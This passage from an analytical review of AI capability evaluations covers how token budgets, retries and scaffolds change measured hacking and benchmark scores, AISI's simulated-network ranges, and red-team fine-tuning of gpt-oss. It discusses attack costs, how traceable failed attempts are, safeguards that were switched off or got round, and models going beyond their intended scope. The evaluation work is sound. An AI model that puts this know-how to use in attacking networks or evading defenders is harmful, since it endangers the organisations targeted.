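| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

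On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts were no better than one until each attempt had more than 2 million tokens. The model has to explore the code and build up a solution, and it loses that work when it restarts. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once each had about 22,000 tokens, because a new attempt at a question takes few tokens. Hacking tasks are more like the software benchmarks, although the study did not compare one attempt with ten on them. If the resemblance holds, an evaluator with a fixed budget should give each attempt enough tokens to finish before adding more attempts.

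The HealthBench result deserves less weight than its size suggests. The benchmark gives graded scores, so the team had to set a passing mark and chose the median across all attempts. About half of single attempts therefore pass by definition, and the rise to 78.4% reflects ordinary variation in the quality of answers. The automatic grader also made errors. In a sample that two stronger models graded consistently, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The team argue that such errors cancel out on average. But when only the best of ten attempts counts, errors in the model's favour raise the result and errors against it mostly have no effect, so some of the gain is probably spurious. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, because the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a similar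 check.

### How newer models improved

A higher score can mean that a model solves more tasks, solves the same tasks more often or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves at least twice. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks. The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty, with the token estimates converted to percentages.

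| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Short hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while token use clearly fell on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, reach and reliability improved more for harder tasks. The paper therefore attributes progress mainly to reach and reliability. That is fair for the benchmarks as a group, but it understates the efficiency gains in hacking. On the 27 hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, so efficiency improved even for attacks that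 were already possible.

Higher reliability means more frequent first-try success on the tasks a model can solve. The increase wasn't universal, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks in AISI's follow-up, according to The Decoder.

The team found that splitting the budget into ten attempts helped newer models less on all five benchmarks, as it should if newer models succeed more often on each attempt. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, and so did Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Splitting the budget can hurt because a problem that takes 3 million tokens can't be solved in attempts that stop at 1 million, no matter how many there are. Resubmission also tended to add less for newer models on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, apparently because their first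 answers were right more often.

The trend may reflect newer models' greater ability to find and correct their mistakes within a long attempt, which makes a fresh start less useful. Newer models may also have less room to improve, since a model that solves 90% of tasks in one attempt can gain at most 10 percentage points from more attempts. The published averages don't separate these explanations. The difference matters for oversight, because if models are correcting more of their own mistakes, much of the trial and error would have moved inside the attempt, whereas if they just have less room to improve, there might be less trial and error overall.

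Six models are also too few to establish the trend firmly. The trend was strongest on TerminalBench, where the newer model gained less from parallel attempts in 13 of the 15 pairs. If release date had no effect, a trend at least that strong in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time. The corresponding figures for the other benchmarks range from 14% to 47%. All five trends point the same way, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but they are not independent because they come from the same six models.

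Results from three models from each of two companies also cannot show what caused the improvement, or whether it would appear with a different scaffold. FrontierMath, which has the largest gains in the table, contributed only 12 problems, so each one changes reach by more than 8 percentage points. The team warn that newer models' training data may also have included some of these public problems. A model trained on a problem can solve it on the first try without being any better at mathematics.

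### One attempt by a newer model against ten by an older one

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison with many more models but only one kind of task. It collected the results of 66 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. It divided the models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Fourteen models came before that date and 52 after it. All of them wrote each program directly from the problem statement, with no scaffold, so better software around the model cannot explain the newer models' advantage.

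On the 350 hard problems, the older models succeeded in 3.8% of attempts and solved 7.0% of the problems when given ten attempts at each. The newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt, about four times the share the older models solved in ten.

Ten attempts also helped the older models much less than they would have if the attempts were independent. A simulation that assumed independence, based on each model's estimated ability and each problem's difficulty, predicted that the models would solve 19.6% of the problems at least once. Meng and colleagues conclude that the failures were systematic, meaning that a model that failed a problem once was likely to fail it again.

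The older models' successes were concentrated on a few problems. They succeeded in 3.8% of all attempts but on only 7.0% of the problems, so they succeeded in more than half of their attempts on the problems they solved at least once. A typical older model either could solve a hard problem fairly reliably or had little chance of solving it. This pattern would arise even if the attempts did not influence one another, provided each model had the knowledge for a few hard problems and lacked it for the rest. In that case, changing the prompt would help less than the correlation suggests.

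This comparison counts attempts but does not measure computing. Newer models use more computing per attempt, and the records do not include token counts, so they cannot show how the older models would have done with the same total computing budget. A newer model may also try several approaches and discard the failures before it writes its one answer. The test was also limited to ten attempts. A hundred or a thousand attempts might have solved more of the hard problems, as the rare successes in *Large Language Monkeys* suggest.

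Most of the paper is instead about whether recent models have improved especially fast on hard tasks. It starts with records from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents on tasks of known length. On tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes, success rates rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 a year afterwards. A model in which each AI system has a single ability score predicted a rise of 39 points a year for the later period, so the speed-up need not reflect a sudden change in the kind of progress. A rise in ability barely changes the success rate when a task is far too hard, but the same rise has a large effect as ability approaches the task's difficulty.

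For tasks longer than four hours, the actual rise of 21 points a year exceeded the predicted 13. On LiveCodeBench, too, some of the gain remained after adjusting for general ability, raising the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. Leaving out OpenAI's models reduced that estimate by about two-thirds. General ability still explained most of the result, so even if models have scored near zero on a dangerous task for several generations, steady general progress alone could bring frequent success soon afterwards.

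### Easy questions and consistent answers

All of these studies measure how often a model can do something hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations. The 18 models had one turn to answer, with no tools and no chance to revise.

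The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. They also succeeded at least once in four tries in every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, the five models' average fell to 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

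Such a drop can occur without any unusual weakness, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results exaggerate how often current models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. These visual errors are less relevant to attacks through a command line, which need little vision, than to a novice in a laboratory, who might well send a model photographs of what went wrong.

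Unreliability on single answers also does not translate directly into unreliability on long tasks. If each step of a ten-step attack succeeded 97% of the time and any failure ended the attack, the whole attack would succeed about 74% of the time. An agent that could notice a failed step and repeat it once would complete all ten steps more than 99% of the time, assuming the second try was as likely to work as the first. However, about a quarter of its successful attacks would include at least one failed step, which a defender on a live network might be able to see.

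## Cyber tests from occasional to consistent success

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the tests began with questions in a chat window, then progressed to single puzzles and later to whole simulated networks. During 2026, the best models went from occasional success on those networks to success in every completed run. AISI also published enough about budgets and costs to show how much the result depends on them.

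### Larger budgets for single tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a test of whether the usual budgets were too small, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result.

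Extra budget rarely changed the scores of earlier models, because those models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at that limit would have recorded all of them as beyond the models' ability.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates what this could mean for a safety decision with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

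Attempts of this length are still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost less than $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500, a small sum for a company developing frontier models.

The expected number of tokens per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows, so AISI suggests looking for the budget that minimizes it. In AISI's hypothetical example, where the success rate rises evenly with each doubling of the budget, the best limit is about 3 million tokens per attempt, and each success takes about 36 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, each success takes about 130 million. An attacker with many targets might well prefer the smaller limit, but an evaluator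 who stopped there would report a success rate of about 8% and miss every task that needs a longer attempt. The budget that minimizes tokens per success is therefore useful for estimating how many tokens an attack would take, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do.

The samples were large enough to show that budgets matter, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

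### Why a larger budget lengthens the time horizon

The budget also affects the time horizon, a popular summary of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives every task in the narrow suite a human completion time, based on timed expert attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to a model's success rates, which generally fall as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

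When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the current frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget let more attempts finish without making the models more skilled. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small cap hardly affects ten-minute tasks but stops many attempts at ten-hour tasks partway through.

For example, suppose a model would succeed in nine of ten attempts at an eight-hour task, but only two of those successes would come within 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator using that cap would record a success rate of 20% instead of 90%. Enough results like this on long tasks would make the fitted curve drop below 80% at a much shorter task length. AISI found the link between task length and token use even when it looked only at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, so inefficient agents don't fully explain it.

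The estimates in hours are uncertain. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more when AISI described it, and the longest took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably extends the curve beyond the data. Some results also do not fit the pattern. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed all six long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for such models.

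AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, but the cap distorts that comparison too. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated from runs under the cap that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend even with the cap.

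### Extra spending on attack and defence

If attackers gain more from extra computing than defenders do, cheaper computing favours attackers. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared attack and defence using the same simple type of agent. The attack tasks were from Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two simulated incidents, which the agent had to answer by searching a company's security logs. They ran the agent three times on each task, mostly with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt, and then recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80.

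| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit | Attack score, full budget | Defence score, $0.80 limit | Defence score, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained much more on attack than on defence. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, but it had already solved most of the attack challenges for less than $0.80 each. Kassianik's team also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defence questions with a $4.20 limit. Its score was 0.9 points higher than with the $2.10 limit (95% interval −4.9 to +6.9).

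Kassianik and colleagues suggest that on attack tasks, extra spending lets the agent explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. On defence tasks, it often pays for further searches after the agent has missed the key evidence.

The contrast is plausible, but 31 questions from one public dataset are weak evidence for it. Some models seem to have memorised many of the answers. Given only the question and no tools, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% on defence and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. A bigger budget doesn't help when a model has memorised the answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 also had little room to improve above 91%.

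Refusals affected some attack scores more than spending did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the attack challenges, so it scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model scored 87.2%, although other things may have changed between the two runs. A low score from a public version of a model may therefore reflect the developer's safeguards, and may not apply to someone who can get around them.

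### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills, whereas single tasks mostly test one at a time. The Last Ones, the 32-step range mentioned earlier, has about 20 machines in four parts of a company network, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts with access to the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. In the records that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model was told whether it had finished the whole attack but got no signal of partial progress.

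Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Since three attempts reached step 32, the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. There may be a difficult stretch around the middle of the attack, with easier steps after it.

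Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). The model got stuck in the network's office IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that such jumps can come without a new model release, so a developer who tests an early checkpoint may underestimate the version that customers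 get.

Both ranges were easier than most real targets. Neither had staff watching for intruders or software to block them. Setting off security alerts also didn't lower the model's score, so an attack that tried hundreds of passwords would have scored the same as a stealthy one. The results therefore show that a model could find its way through a weakly defended network, but not how far it would get before someone noticed.

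### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network using AISI's technical report. The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and it separates the corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software on individual machines. AISI planted no route through the network, so a model had to find its own.

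The agent began on a machine that could reach the network, but it had no login for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to gain control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

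| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra had the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Many headlines used that time, but the median run took almost three times as long.

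GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With the 50-million-token cap from the March study, at least half of its twelve successes would have counted as failures.

These first-try successes involved a lot of trial and error. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Some of those experiments presumably failed, and each may have left traces that a security team could have found.

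Nobody was looking for such traces. Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to its warnings. The test therefore measured whether the models could reach the goal when nobody was trying to stop them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need active defenders, partly because models may soon solve most ranges without them.

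Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to think that defenders would make a difference. In its evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the newer model's gains elsewhere. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was not fully hardened. Its machines lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well with the simulation software.

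A mistake in the set-up also helped the models. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. Every run had the same fault, so 23 successes in a row cannot show how often the models would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

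AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit help with hacking. The results therefore apply to someone with unrestricted access to the models, such as a thief who had stolen them, and are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

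AISI kept internet access off throughout. Long agent tests have caused incidents. After one involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope.

Zorz reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the models' results. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol in particular might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

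### How much notice the earlier results gave

On The Last Ones, step counts gave more advance warning than completion rates. Every model before Mythos Preview had a completion rate of zero. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, finished none of its ten attempts but got halfway through the steps on average. A report that gave only completion rates would not have distinguished it from far weaker models.

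Step counts can't predict when a model will finish, because the steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they cannot sustain a long plan. The sudden arrival of the first completions would also have been hard to predict from the averages, because Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended only about two steps beyond Opus 4.6's average.

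After that, success was occasional before it became more frequent, with 3 completions in 10 and then 6 in 10. There was less warning on Cooling Tower, where one checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed and a later one finished three times, with no new model name to alert outsiders. In hindsight, the first checkpoint's failure was informative because it got stuck on ordinary computer systems, which it could already get through some of the time on The Last Ones.

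Models had no period of occasional success on Zero Energy. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of the newer Claude Mythos 5. Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next OpenAI model that AISI tried on the range solved it every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

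The change was probably less abrupt than it looks. The range was new, so AISI had no record of earlier models getting gradually closer. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a low chance of success rather than none. If it had a dozen attempts, for example, its true success rate could have been as high as 22%. But GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes suggest a rate of at least 76% under the same conditions, so the improvement would still have been large.

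A measure of partial progress might have helped here too, though it would have been harder to design because Zero Energy had no planted route, and so no fixed list of steps to count. An evaluator could instead record how many machines or accounts the agent had taken over, or whether it had reached the management systems. A result of no successes doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol regularly reached those systems, which would have been a warning, or never got past the first machine, which would have been more reassuring.

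Tests of individual skills gave some warning of the change on Zero Energy. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. These gains are smaller than the change on Zero Energy, but small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Without retries, a model that succeeded at each step 85% of the time would complete only 4% of twenty-step attacks, compared with 82% for a model that succeeded 99% of the time. Retries would narrow the gap. Evaluators who see high scores on separate skills should still expect success on long attacks soon, even if completion rates are zero.

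Real attacks could also benefit from earlier partial successes, which these tests exclude. RAND saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Evaluators who reset the network after every attempt would count the first model's work as a failure, even though it might have made the next attack easier on a real network.

Once a model solves a range every time, the completion rate can no longer show improvement, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 60% less. A security team would have about 15 hours to notice an attack at the newer model's pace, instead of nearly two days.

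## Experiments with scaffolds and further training

AISI suspects that a better scaffold would have improved the results on Zero Energy. Other researchers have measured the effect of changing only the software around a model, or of training the model further before the test.

### What a scaffold adds

Many researchers call a scaffold a harness. It controls what the model sees, how the model's actions take effect and when the attempt ends, according to *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks. The simplest common design, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. More complex scaffolds add parts that can replace extra attempts or make them more useful.

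Tools let a model test an idea within an attempt. On the payroll task, a model with a command line can look up which server holds a file. Without the command line, it would have to guess, and each wrong guess could use up an attempt.

Memory, such as the summaries in McFadyen's experiments, lets a model continue a long attempt. A scaffold can also carry notes from a failed attempt into the next one. This makes later attempts more useful, but they are no longer independent, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them.

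A plan can stop the agent from using its whole token budget on a side issue, but the agent may keep following a bad plan. In one run that METR (2026) examined, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

A check before submission can catch an error that would otherwise end the attempt, such as the decoy string in attempt 3 of the payroll example. The checker can be a test program or a second call to the model.

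Some scaffolds choose among several candidate actions at every step. In METR's Triframe, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others compare the proposals. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated action.

Choosing among proposed actions at each step can raise the success rate much more than repeating the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model proposes the right action 80% of the time at each. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. With two independent proposals per step and a perfect judge, the rate rises to 66%. Reaching that rate by repeating the whole task would take nearly ten attempts. If the judge picks at random, the second proposal adds nothing.

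Actions that a scaffold rejects never reach the target network, so a mistake that would trigger an alert with one scaffold may leave no trace with another.

### Improving a hacking agent for under $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. They took an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and an existing scaffold, and tried five changes:

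- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more rounds of action within an attempt;
- having the model read its last failed attempt and write advice for the next one;
- training the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks;
- having the model redesign its scaffold, using scores on practice tasks as a guide.

The main test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The original agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts. With eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one high-end AI chip), costing less than $36, the best change raised this rate to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

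Part of that gain comes from retrying, because the 58% is pass@1 and the largest gains are in pass@k. If every puzzle had a 58% success rate, a second attempt would raise the score to 82%. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so a second attempt would have helped less, but the budget allowed up to 33.

A fairer comparison keeps the budget the same. On these puzzles, the same money paid for either 33 plain attempts or at most 15 with advice from earlier failures, and the attempts with advice achieved more.

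Wei and colleagues also distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those where failed attempts affect later ones. An attacker can repeatedly test a copy of a program on their own computer, whereas a live login page may lock the account after a few failures. Against the live page, the attacker has to make any improvements beforehand and then succeed in one attempt. That is harder on a small compute budget, since one round of training, including data collection and testing, used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours available. Improvements that need little compute therefore help most when the attacker can test privately and failures have no consequences.

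The puzzles were easy and the model dates from 2024, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much the same methods would improve a current model.

### One model in several scaffolds

The best recent comparison of scaffolds is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which used one protocol to run three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A scaffold's success rate typically differed from the average by at most about 3 percentage points, and a model's by at most about 8.

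One model, Inkling, was an exception to the average, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. Token use varied more than success did. For example, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

METR also found no clear difference when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

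Leaderboards can give a different impression. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro differed by 9.5 points between a standard scaffold and Claude Code, more than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. METR initially gave both scaffolds in its comparison the same token budget, whereas leaderboard entries may differ in budget as well as scaffold.

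Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger effects on general assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files. The study ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software bug, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

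It is also unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Starace predicted that they would, but at the harder level Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), found the opposite pattern on a coding benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far richer one.

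There is less evidence about hacking. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which developed the model.

| Scaffold | Challenges solved | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
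| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | $97 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | $104 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, working separately | 17 | $7,322 | $431 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 | $288 |

Different scaffolds solved different challenges. GCAI solved two challenges, in 1.5 and 3.5 minutes, on which Claude Code and Codex ran out of time, after 30 minutes and two hours respectively. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of scaffolds is best. But they ran each scaffold only once per challenge and did not report the obvious control, four attempts with the same scaffold. Claude Code might also have reached 17 with three more tries. The two extra successes from sharing findings could easily be due to chance.

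### What a fair comparison holds constant

Some of these disagreements arise because other things changed along with the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* used the same tasks, model version, serving software, context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), time limit and random seeds for each scaffold. It also counted the tokens used in extra model calls, such as those for writing summaries. Otherwise, a scaffold like Triframe could make many calls for each action and appear to use no more tokens than a simple loop.

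The number of attempts and the scoring rule also have to match, as the $36 experiment shows. The tools and internet access must match as well, unless the evaluator is testing them. Even the grader can favour one scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different version of a software component from the grader, which spoiled 13 attempts.

Token counts can be compared only if they are defined the same way. Vats and Golev (2026) reported in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, with success rates within 8 points of each other. With one of the models, the scaffold that used fewer tokens averaged only about 750 per turn. That is suspiciously low for an agent that would normally reread its instructions and history every turn, so part of the gap may come from how tokens were counted.

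An evaluator who tunes a scaffold on the test tasks will overestimate how well the scaffold works. Wei's team avoided this by using 54 puzzles for practice and keeping the 36 test puzzles separate. They also counted training and redesign against the attacker's budget.

Comparing agents at a single budget can also mislead if scores are still rising at that budget, as METR (2026) warned in July. For example, a scaffold that makes several calls per action might do worse than a simple loop at 1 million tokens but better at 50 million.

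A matched comparison isolates what the scaffold contributes. For evaluators who instead want to know the most a model can do, METR (2024) advised testing several versions and using the best.

### Training gpt-oss before testing it

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had few ways to intervene after the release, and tests of the released version alone could miss what an attacker might turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to build the most dangerous version themselves before the release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

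The team made a version of the model that didn't refuse harmful requests, then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it learned to search the web while answering questions. For hacking, it practiced on 264 challenges using a command line and a web browser. The team kept professional-level challenges for the test and blocked websites with published solutions.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could use the browser. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of the team's four biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Training made little difference to hacking performance. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints.

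Repeated attempts helped less than the scaffold arithmetic might suggest. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve the biology results. Letting the model choose among several next actions, as Triframe does, added at most four percentage points to the hacking results. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

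OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for High capability in both fields, so a weaker model was reassuring. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, since attackers could already download those. The trained gpt-oss roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best of them in biology. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

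The comparison with other open models probably overstated the added risk, because the team did not give those models the same training. The hacking result is less reliable as an upper limit, because many failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or giving up too soon, and a better scaffold might have reduced these. The team acknowledged that its scaffolds were simple. It also warned that successive releases could each add little risk but together raise it to a dangerous level.

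METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to show how scores changed with more test-time compute, which OpenAI did for one evaluation. METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss ranked against o3 but not how close either model was to those thresholds.

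### Counting an expert's help

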